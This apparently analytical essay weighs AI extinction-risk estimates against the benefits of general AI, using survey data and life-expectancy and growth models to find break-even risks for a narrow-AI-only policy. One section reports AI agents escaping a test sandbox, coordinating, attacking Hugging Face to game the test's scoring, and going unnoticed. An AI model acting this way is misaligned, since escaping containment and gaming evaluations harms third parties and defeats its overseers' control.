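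Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. People who go to a talk on extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the adapted question also included a short addition about AI development going "unimpeded".

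Interviews with people inside the companies have a similar problem. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, held with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviewees know things that outsiders don't, but their estimates can't be taken as representative of their colleagues' views.

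AI Impacts has a better defence against the charge that its survey disproportionately attracted worried people. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. In 2023, about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Grace also looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median answer was 5 percent, the same as for everyone. This makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

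Wording can matter even more. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 percent rather than 5, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her reply is persuasive about the median, but the experiment suggests that many people have no settled number in mind.

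Answers to other questions in the AI Impacts survey support that suspicion. Portfolio reports that the researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. It's hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. Even the rise in the median risk from 5 to 10 percent may be smaller than it looks. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, so the median would have been lower if a few in every hundred had picked a lower number.

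Forecasts may also understate the default risk, because forecasters can expect governments to intervene. One reader of Hanania's essay points out that some of the optimists probably assume a ban or strict controls. The formula starts from the risk without the narrow-only policy, so using a forecast that already assumes such restrictions would understate the policy's benefit.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers don't add independent evidence, because they probably reflect what people have written, which now includes many mentions of 10 percent.

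Among people who build AI, it is common to put the default risk at several percent and also common to put it near zero. These estimates are too rough to show whether the policy would remove six percentage points of risk or seven. They can settle whether the policy is worth adopting only if the break-even reduction turns out to be very small or very large.

### The test that got out

Most arguments about loss of control used to rest on thought experiments. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to smartmania.cz, the research groups METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and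 to outwit it. According to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the attack, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The attack is good evidence for several steps in the argument about loss of control. The agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, coordinated in large numbers and got past the barriers meant to contain them. The people in charge failed to notice in time. Researchers had predicted these failures for years.

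Other steps remain untested. The agents were already in a hacking exercise, so breaking into computers was close to what their operators had asked for. They were apparently pursuing a better score rather than lasting power. They also didn't have to survive a determined effort by companies and governments to shut them down, as a system would have to before it could threaten humanity.

The more surprising the attack would be in a safe world, the more it should raise the estimates. Suppose someone starts at 10 percent and thinks such an attack is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which raises their estimate to about 18 percent. If the attack is only 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous world, because immature software often fails in embarrassing ways, the estimate rises to about 12 percent. AI Impacts and the Forecasting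 Research Institute both collected their answers before these incidents.

Restricting breadth alone doesn't prevent accidents like this attack. A system that could only hack would count as narrow, and hundreds of copies acting on their own might have carried out much the same attack. Aguirre's rule would treat such a system more strictly than a narrow-only policy does, because it also considers the system's autonomy and skill.

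### The risk that narrow tools carry

Narrow AI can do serious harm, and forecasters expect it to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 70 percent. They most often named software errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as likely causes, followed by military systems. Narrow AI could cause all of these. But an event with 50 deaths is far smaller than the catastrophes that would justify the policy, so a ban on general AI could fail to prevent most of the AI accidents that make the news and still remove most of the danger to humanity.

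Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Keeping AI slow would thus prevent about half of the increase, and the rest would happen anyway because criminals can already fake voices and automate their messages. Cybercrime would be catastrophic only if an attack disabled power, water or hospitals across whole countries for a long time. Narrow hacking tools might make such an attack easier, but they would also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses.

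In biology, narrow models may be more dangerous than general ones. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used a model trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. The model's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but another developer might include them, and a policy of allowing only narrow AI would not prohibit that.

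A design still has to be carried out in the laboratory, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In the trial, 153 novices were randomly assigned to a group with chatbots from mid-2025 or a group with only the internet. About 5 percent of the chatbot group completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though.

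The trial suggests that withdrawing the chatbots of 2025 would have removed little of this risk. Newer models may help novices more, and the trial doesn't show what human-level general AI could do. The trial is also somewhat reassuring about narrow design models, because a beginner who can't complete basic laboratory work gains little from a clever design. But although the policy would remove the chatbots a novice would need as tutors, it would still allow design models that a trained biologist could use, so officials would have to control dangerous biological models separately.

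Autonomous weapons would also remain, since software that recognises a target and steers towards it is very narrow AI. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit on the risks of AI, warns in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate "who to kill in a war". One such weapon kills few people. The larger danger is that a false alarm grows into a war between two nuclear powers because they rely on machines that react faster than their commanders can think. There is no reliable estimate of that risk. A narrow-only policy could raise it if armed forces that can't have general AI spend more on autonomous weapons.

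Aguirre thinks people can govern the risks of narrow tools as they govern the risks of other powerful technologies. This is plausible for weapons and critical infrastructure, where governments already license and inspect equipment, but less convincing for software that anyone can copy.

### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

The share of risk that the policy blocks can also shrink over time, because narrow systems may become general without anyone announcing it.

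A company could combine narrow systems by connecting a planning program, a coding program and fifty others, with software that passes each job to the right one. A regulator who approved every part separately might never examine the whole. If the combined system could do most jobs, the policy would give up little benefit, but it would also permit something close to the general AI it is meant to forbid. Keeping people in charge of the combined system, as Aguirre proposes, would make it safer but slower.

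Training can also broaden a system's abilities. Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by its need for retraining before it can take on new tasks, but a system learns its abilities from data, and its developers have to test it to find out what it has learned. Language models learned to translate and do arithmetic although their developers had at first trained them only to predict text. A large model for writing software might likewise have to learn about business, law and human instructions, since programs deal with all of these. A model trained only on protein sequences has far less opportunity to learn about them. Limits on training data therefore restrict a system more reliably than a label on the product. A chatbot merely instructed to answer medical questions is still a general system, and a user may find a way around the instructions.

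The most worrying narrow system would be one that excels at AI research. It might be useless for medicine or war, but it could help its owners build a general system quickly and in private. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. A policy that permitted this speciality could lose much of its effect, which is presumably why the American and British bills both single it out.

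Finally, some companies have already published the complete files of their general models, and a law can't retrieve every copy. People can keep running these models, retraining them and connecting them to other software. The policy can still stop companies from training stronger models. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous people could make the released ones. If released models account for two of the ten points of default risk, the policy can remove at most 80 percent of the risk, however well officials enforce it.

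### The case that there is little to remove

Some experts think the default risk is so low that the policy would accomplish almost nothing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to remain in control of advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They also expect AI to cause accidents and inequality, as earlier technologies did, and would prepare for its dangers by making society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

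Other evidence fits their view that extinction isn't the main problem. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their primary concern. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers split almost evenly over whether the world should develop AI faster or slower. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 round framed its extinction question, and reports critics' view that speculative scenarios distract the public from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

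Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. A researcher can name misinformation as the main concern and still believe there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. A normal future could be by far the most likely outcome and still leave a 10 percent chance of disaster. To show that the policy removes almost no risk, they would have to argue that disaster is nearly impossible. The escape of OpenAI's agents makes that harder to argue, because the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends on people keeping control.

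If the sceptics are right, slow adoption also limits the benefits the policy gives up, but it doesn't necessarily reduce any danger the policy itself creates. A policy that blocks 70 percent of the risk and adds one percentage point makes people safer only if the default risk is above about 1.4 percent. More than a quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey may put the risk below that, and on their estimates the policy would be a mistake even if it gave up no benefits.

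## The break-even point measured in years of life

Measuring both the benefits and the dangers of general AI in years of life lets us calculate how dangerous the AI must be before a ban lengthens the average life.

Bostrom makes this calculation for superintelligence, and he says it doesn't depend on where general AI ends and superintelligence begins. He counts only people alive today. This is a form of the person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matter. His calculation therefore gives no weight to the later generations that a catastrophe would prevent from being born.

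### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never launches it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live, which is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's, and people live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

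Let p be the probability that the launch fails. Launching gives the average person (1 − p) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The limit is as high as 97.1 percent because success multiplies the average remaining life by 35, to 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which success brings only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be untreatable. The limit then falls to 33 percent. It rises again if life after the launch is also better: to 67 percent if each year is worth twice as much as a year now, and to 93 percent if it is worth ten times as much. With 1,400 years, better quality of life makes almost no difference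 because the limit is already close to 100 percent.

So the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom calls it conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people. But when a reader complained that the figure looked arbitrary, he agreed he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

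The launch-or-never model describes a permanent ban under which narrow AI contributes nothing to medicine. The retained share corrects for that. General AI adds 1,360 years in the model, and if narrow tools eventually delivered a share s of them, the limit would be

(1 − s) × 1,360 ÷ 1,400

This extension isn't in Bostrom's paper. If narrow tools delivered 30 percent of the extra years that general AI would, people would live another 448 years on average without general AI, and a permanent ban would shorten the average life unless the risk were above 68 percent. Narrow tools would have to deliver about 90 percent of the extra years to lower that threshold to 10 percent, the median researcher's estimate of the risk in the AI Impacts survey. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and counts only living people therefore has a strong case against a permanent ban.

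### A ten-year delay

Most of that case disappears if the ban is temporary, because people who survive the delay still get the long life afterwards. Bostrom's appendix has a formula for the life expectancy of people who wait. He uses it to look for the best length of delay and doesn't work out the ten-year example, so the results below apply his formula to that example.

Before the launch, everyone faces the same risk of dying each year, 1 in 40, which matches the 40 years of remaining life. After ten years, 77.9 percent of people are still alive and 22.1 percent have died. Averaged over everyone, including those who died early, people live 8.8 years during the delay. If the delay has removed all the risk from AI, the survivors then live another 1,400 years on average:

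8.8 + 0.779 × 1,400 ≈ 1,099 years

Launching now gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years of life, where p is the risk of catastrophe. With no risk, that would be 1,400 years, about 301 more than the average person would get with the delay. A catastrophe would take away all 1,400. The break-even risk is therefore 301 ÷ 1,400, or 21.5 percent. If the risk of launching now is lower than that, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would shorten the average life.

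The same result can be reached more directly:

break-even risk = chance of dying during the delay × limit for a permanent ban

Here that is 22.1 percent of 97.1 percent. The formula makes it easy to see what happens when success brings a shorter or longer life:

| Average years left after success | Break-even risk, permanent ban | Break-even risk, ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 33.3% | 7.4% |
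| 80 | 50.0% | 11.1% |
| 200 | 80.0% | 17.7% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 21.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 22.1% |

The second row gives the model's result if general AI halves the death rate and does nothing else. The last row is relevant to a complaint from the discussion of the paper, that Bostrom could have made nearly any risk look worth taking by assuming people would live a million years after the launch. The complaint is correct for a permanent ban, but for a ten-year delay the break-even risk can't exceed 22.1 percent however long people live afterwards, because that is the share of people who would die before the launch.

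These figures all assume that the delay removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, people who survive the delay still face the remaining risk at launch. If the risk of launching now is 30 percent, launching now gives 980 years on average, and waiting is better only if the risk falls below about 10.9 percent by the end of the ten years. Cutting the risk from 30 to 15 percent would therefore leave the average person worse off than launching now.

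The required cut is smaller when the starting risk is higher, because the people who die while waiting lose less if the launch would probably have killed them anyway. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delay has to bring it below 36.6 percent, a cut of about 13 points instead of 19. If it starts at 80 percent, a cut of 5 points is enough.

### Too many deaths in the model

The constant death rate makes the algebra simple, but it greatly exaggerates the loss from a ten-year delay. If 1 person in 40 died every year, a world of eight billion would have 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year.

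Both numbers are reasonable for their own purposes. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people die near the end of that time rather than at an even rate throughout it. Assuming an even rate causes little error over a whole lifetime, but it predicts almost three times too many deaths over the next ten years.

At 62 million deaths a year, about 7.8 percent of people would die during the delay. The average person would live 9.6 years in that time, and waiting for perfectly safe AI would give

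9.6 + 0.922 × 1,400 ≈ 1,300 years

The break-even risk is then about 7 percent instead of 21.5 percent. It should be somewhat higher, since the people alive today will be ten years older by the end. This correction uses Bostrom's count of deaths and keeps his figure of 1,400 years, but he doesn't make it himself.

The choice of death rate can reverse the conclusion about whether to delay. If the risk of launching now is 10 percent, the survey median, launching now gives an average of 1,260 years of life. With Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year delay gives at most 1,099 years, so no amount of safety research could justify it. With the actual number of deaths, the delay gives up to 1,300 years and is worthwhile if researchers can bring the risk below about 3 percent. If the starting risk is 30 percent, they would have to bring it below about 25 percent using the actual number of deaths, compared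 with 10.9 percent using Bostrom's rate.

Someone who dies during the delay also loses more years of life in this model than in ordinary medicine, where a frail man of 90 has far fewer years left than a girl of 15. If superintelligence could rejuvenate him, he would lose about 1,400 years by dying just before the launch, as many as she would. So the number of people who die during the delay matters much more than their ages. If general AI cured diseases without reversing ageing, age would matter again, and far fewer years of life would be lost to the delay.

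### Narrow medicine during the delay

Better narrow medicine lowers the break-even risk because fewer people die while waiting for safe AI. Suppose it halves the death rate from the first day of the ban. On Bostrom's assumptions, 11.8 percent of people then die in ten years instead of 22.1 percent, and waiting for safe AI gives about 1,245 years of life. The break-even risk falls from 21.5 to 11.1 percent. If the calculation starts from the actual number of deaths instead, the break-even risk falls from about 7 to about 3 percent.

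Halving deaths from the first day is an extreme assumption. Narrow tools that took five years to take effect would do less, because people who died in those years would still miss the launch. Even so, moderate success in narrow medicine could affect the conclusion as much as a large disagreement about AI risk.

Bostrom accepts the principle and recalculates his delays for a world in which the death rate suddenly drops to the level he expects from superintelligence. But one reader objected in the discussion below the paper that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The paper covers many combinations of AI risk and safety progress, but it includes medical progress without superintelligence only as a side case, and its main results assume that the death rate won't improve at all before the launch.

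The objection is fair, and the break-even risk depends on how likely narrow medicine is to work. As a rough illustration, if it has an even chance of halving deaths during the delay and otherwise achieves nothing, the break-even risk on Bostrom's assumptions is 16.3 percent. If the chance is one in ten, it is 20.5 percent. The paper's only reason for choosing between these probabilities is a general argument that progress will be slow.

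That argument has some force. Besides the time needed for trials and distribution, Bostrom points out that longevity research has made slow progress so far, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change the world's death rate. He allows that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, and concludes from this that any pause should come as late as possible, when the available tools are strongest. A narrow-only policy could follow that advice only if it kept the strongest medical tools legal, and many of those may be general systems.

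Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the delay might be revived after the launch. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, so cryonics currently has little effect on the average. He expects the social obstacles to remain.

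### Whether a 97 percent risk could be acceptable

The 97 percent limit has drawn the angriest criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. One reader objected that the model then rates killing 97 percent of people as better than leaving everyone alone, if the other 3 percent each get 1,400 years of life. The average would be 42 years per person, the same as when there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

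The reader adds that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. The massacre would leave three percent of humanity, or 240 million people, who could have children and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody.

Bostrom replies that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent, under the stated assumptions, and not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are distributed between people, and it counts the thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first. His later models drop that last assumption and add discounting. He also argues that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the average outcome is the same. The killing would also leave some people with nothing and others with 1,400 years,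 which people who care about equal outcomes would mind.

These replies answer the comparison with a massacre quite well. The massacre is monstrous largely because it sacrifices some people for the benefit of others, whereas in the gamble everyone survives or everyone dies. But the point about future generations doesn't depend on that comparison, and Bostrom's reply doesn't refute it. The point would also apply to a 20 percent risk. The reader notes that in one of Bostrom's models, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still 32 percent.

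In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risk. A risk limit based only on the interests of people alive today is therefore a poor guide for anyone who also cares about future generations.

Even selfish people may not want to maximise their average number of years. Bostrom himself observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average stays the same. Haggstrom guesses in *Full speed ahead!* that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they would think it mad even to ask.

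This is a guess, not a survey result. A person who would accept at most a 1 percent risk of death for the whole benefit of superintelligence treats success as worth only 40.4 years of ordinary life. With Bostrom's death rate, the break-even risk for a ten-year delay would then be about 0.2 percent. Almost any serious estimate of AI risk would justify the delay if it removed most of the danger. The case for delay therefore depends more on how much risk people would accept for a very long life than on whether that life would last 200 years or 1,400.

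### Other outcomes and other people's consent

In the model, everyone either lives a very long life or dies immediately. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. The 10 percent in the AI Impacts survey also covers a permanent loss of human power, so the researchers may expect fewer deaths than that figure suggests. If half of humanity survived a catastrophe and still received the full 1,400 years, its probability would have to be twice as high to justify the same delay. But survivors who had lost control of their future might well not live that long.

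A failed launch could also be worse than death. Several readers worry that whoever controls the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to such a life, and people considered it as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the loss from failure would be twice as large as in Bostrom's model. The break-even risk for a ten-year delay would halve, to about 11 percent. Bostrom's medical assumptions make this possibility harder to dismiss, because technology that can keep people alive for centuries can also do so against their will.

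Success might not lengthen everyone's life either. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the longer life. That would raise the average by less than five hours, so almost no risk would be worth taking. If instead a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the break-even risk for a ten-year delay would be about 17 percent, not far below the original 21.5. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for a benefit they would never receive.

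Bostrom's comparison with surgery is only partly convincing. He likens launching superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, which is a reasonable description of the odds for one person. But a patient decides for himself, and nobody else dies if the operation fails. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

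## The break-even point measured in economic growth

Counting years of life leaves out how well people live. General AI might make everyone much richer, and weighing that against a risk of extinction requires an exchange rate between income and survival. Economists already have one, because governments need it to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air.

### What a year of life is worth

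Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which economists call the value of a statistical life. American agencies use similar figures. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) divides $10 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left to get $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

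That ratio holds at today's incomes. To judge a much richer future, economists also need to know how fast extra income loses its value, which they describe with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, or utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. With today's average American at 6, his formulas give:

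| Income | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

A tenfold rise in income adds 38 percent to utility when γ is 1 but only 15 percent when γ is 2. Someone offered that rise immediately and for life should therefore accept at most a 28 percent chance of dying for it if γ is 1, and 13 percent if γ is 2. Jones (2025) explains in slides from November that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who already live well would rather have more years to enjoy it.

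### How much risk growth can justify

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of running the AI raises income by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI and should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent), because from then on the extra income is worth less than the lives at risk.

A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and its value rises as people get richer. Society should stop when it reaches ten. If γ is 1, that happens after 40 years, when income has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it happens after 4.5 years, when income is up by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, it happens after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2 percent.

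The one-in-three result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the AI carried a 2 percent risk each year instead of 1 percent, society should stop using it when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

His richer model avoids the problem by asking how large a one-off risk would be acceptable. Either everyone dies when the AI is launched, or income grows by 10 percent a year for ever instead of 2 percent. If W is the total welfare that people can expect, the largest acceptable risk is

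cutoff = 1 − W(without AI) ÷ W(with AI)

When γ is 2, Jones's formula for welfare simplifies to

W = 7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which later years lose weight. Jones sets r at 2 percent a year. Half of that is the yearly chance of dying, and the other half is a preference for earlier benefits, after allowing for births. Welfare is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent. It falls to 1.9 percent if γ is 3 and rises to 35 percent if γ is 1.01, which is almost the logarithmic case. (The slides give "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, but in the paper that is true only of 3.)

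When γ is 2, even unlimited growth raises the cutoff only to 7.1 percent. The second term of the formula disappears and welfare reaches its maximum of 350. Ordinary growth of 2 percent already gives 325, so faster growth can add at most 25. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no maximum, so unlimited income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility when the gains are enormous.

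### What narrow AI changes

Jones compares AI with no AI, but the right comparison for a narrow-only policy is between growth with general AI and growth with only narrow AI.

Suppose narrow AI raises growth from 2 to 3 percent and general AI would raise it to 10 percent. With γ at 2, welfare under the policy is 330 instead of 325, and the cutoff is 1 − 330 ÷ 341.7, or 3.4 percent. If general AI would raise growth to 5 percent instead, as in the earlier example, the cutoff is 1.7 percent.

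Narrow AI compares better with general AI when gains are measured in welfare rather than income, because extra income adds less welfare as people get richer. At these growth rates, narrow tools would keep only about 9 percent of general AI's extra income in year ten, but 30 percent of its extra welfare (5 of 16.7 points). They would keep 20 percent of the extra welfare even if general AI made income unlimited.

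A temporary ban again gives up much less than a permanent one. The table shows how large the risk from launching general AI now would have to be before each policy was worthwhile, if the policy removed all of it:

| γ | Permanent ban, no growth from narrow AI | Permanent ban, narrow AI at 3% | Ten-year ban, narrow AI at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
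| 2 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The last two columns apply Jones's equation to policies he doesn't consider. If the default risk is 10 percent, the median in the AI Impacts survey, a ten-year ban that made general AI safe would be worthwhile at every value of γ in the table.

Waiting can be slightly better even if the ban doesn't make general AI safer, for example if γ is 2 and the risk is 10 percent both now and in ten years. Delaying the income gains lowers welfare by 1.3 percent, but it guarantees everyone's next ten years, which would otherwise be at risk. This holds only if general AI's only benefit is higher incomes.

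### When general AI also saves lives

The case for launching is much stronger if general AI also reduces deaths. Jones considers a case in which it halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent if γ is 3.

Extra income is worth less the more a person already has, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year at the same income, apart from discounting. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction. Jones explains in his slides that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

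Narrow AI's effect on medicine therefore matters far more to the result than its effect on growth. If γ is 2 and general AI halves the death rate while narrow AI leaves it unchanged, a permanent narrow-only policy is worthwhile only if it removes a risk above 28 percent. If narrow AI achieved half of the reduction in deaths, the threshold would be 17 percent. If it achieved all of the reduction, the threshold would be 3 percent, and the two kinds of AI would differ only in how rich they made people.

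For a ten-year ban during which narrow AI saves nobody, the break-even risk is 5.6 percent. This is close to the 7 percent found by counting years of life with the actual number of deaths, although the two calculations share few assumptions. If the risk starts at 10 percent, safety progress during the ban has to bring it below about 5.4 percent for the ban to be worthwhile.

Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and his model counts the extra people's welfare. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2024) assumes AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The acceptable risk is then 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to population, but 8 percent if each additional person adds less welfare than the last.

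### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower cutoffs. They consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in society. In their central case, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, society should accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. The cutoff is 45 percent if γ is 1 and about 1 in 87,000 if γ is 2.

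They also consider dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, developing it would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least 196 years away. A system might also start out with good goals that later drift and can't be corrected. If that would kill everyone after 50 years, its probability has to be below 1.2 percent for development to be worthwhile. They find that if the danger keeps growing as people get richer, only a negligible level of it is acceptable.

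The 0.28 percent figure depends heavily on how much a year of life is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. That multiple also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's level of consumption. If a year of life were instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, and everything else stayed the same, their central cutoff would be about 16 percent. The amounts people pay for safety support a ratio much closer to Jones's, so the 0.28 percent figure is weak evidence for a ban.

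### Spending on safety instead of waiting

Safety research might make a ban unnecessary. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it infected. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than GDP per person ($85,000). That estimate counts only people alive today. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations.

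In the baseline case of his model, the optimal budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The risk starts at 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent, and the optimal budget would lower it to 0.67 percent.

That recommendation is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. The programme would cost each American about $134,000 over the decade, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model counts ten years of spending as one. With all ten years counted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first and most effective dollar would buy less than 50 cents' worth of safety. The same problem affects the average of 8.1 percent of GDP that Jones finds across ten million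 combinations of assumptions, a third of which justify no spending even without this correction.

The case for a smaller budget still holds if the risk is higher than 1 percent. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. Over ten years that would cost each American about $8,500, so the spending would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.085 percentage points. If the default risk is 10 percent and research is as effective as Jones assumes, the spending would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth roughly four times the cost. The first projects might be even more cost-effective, since so little has been tried. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

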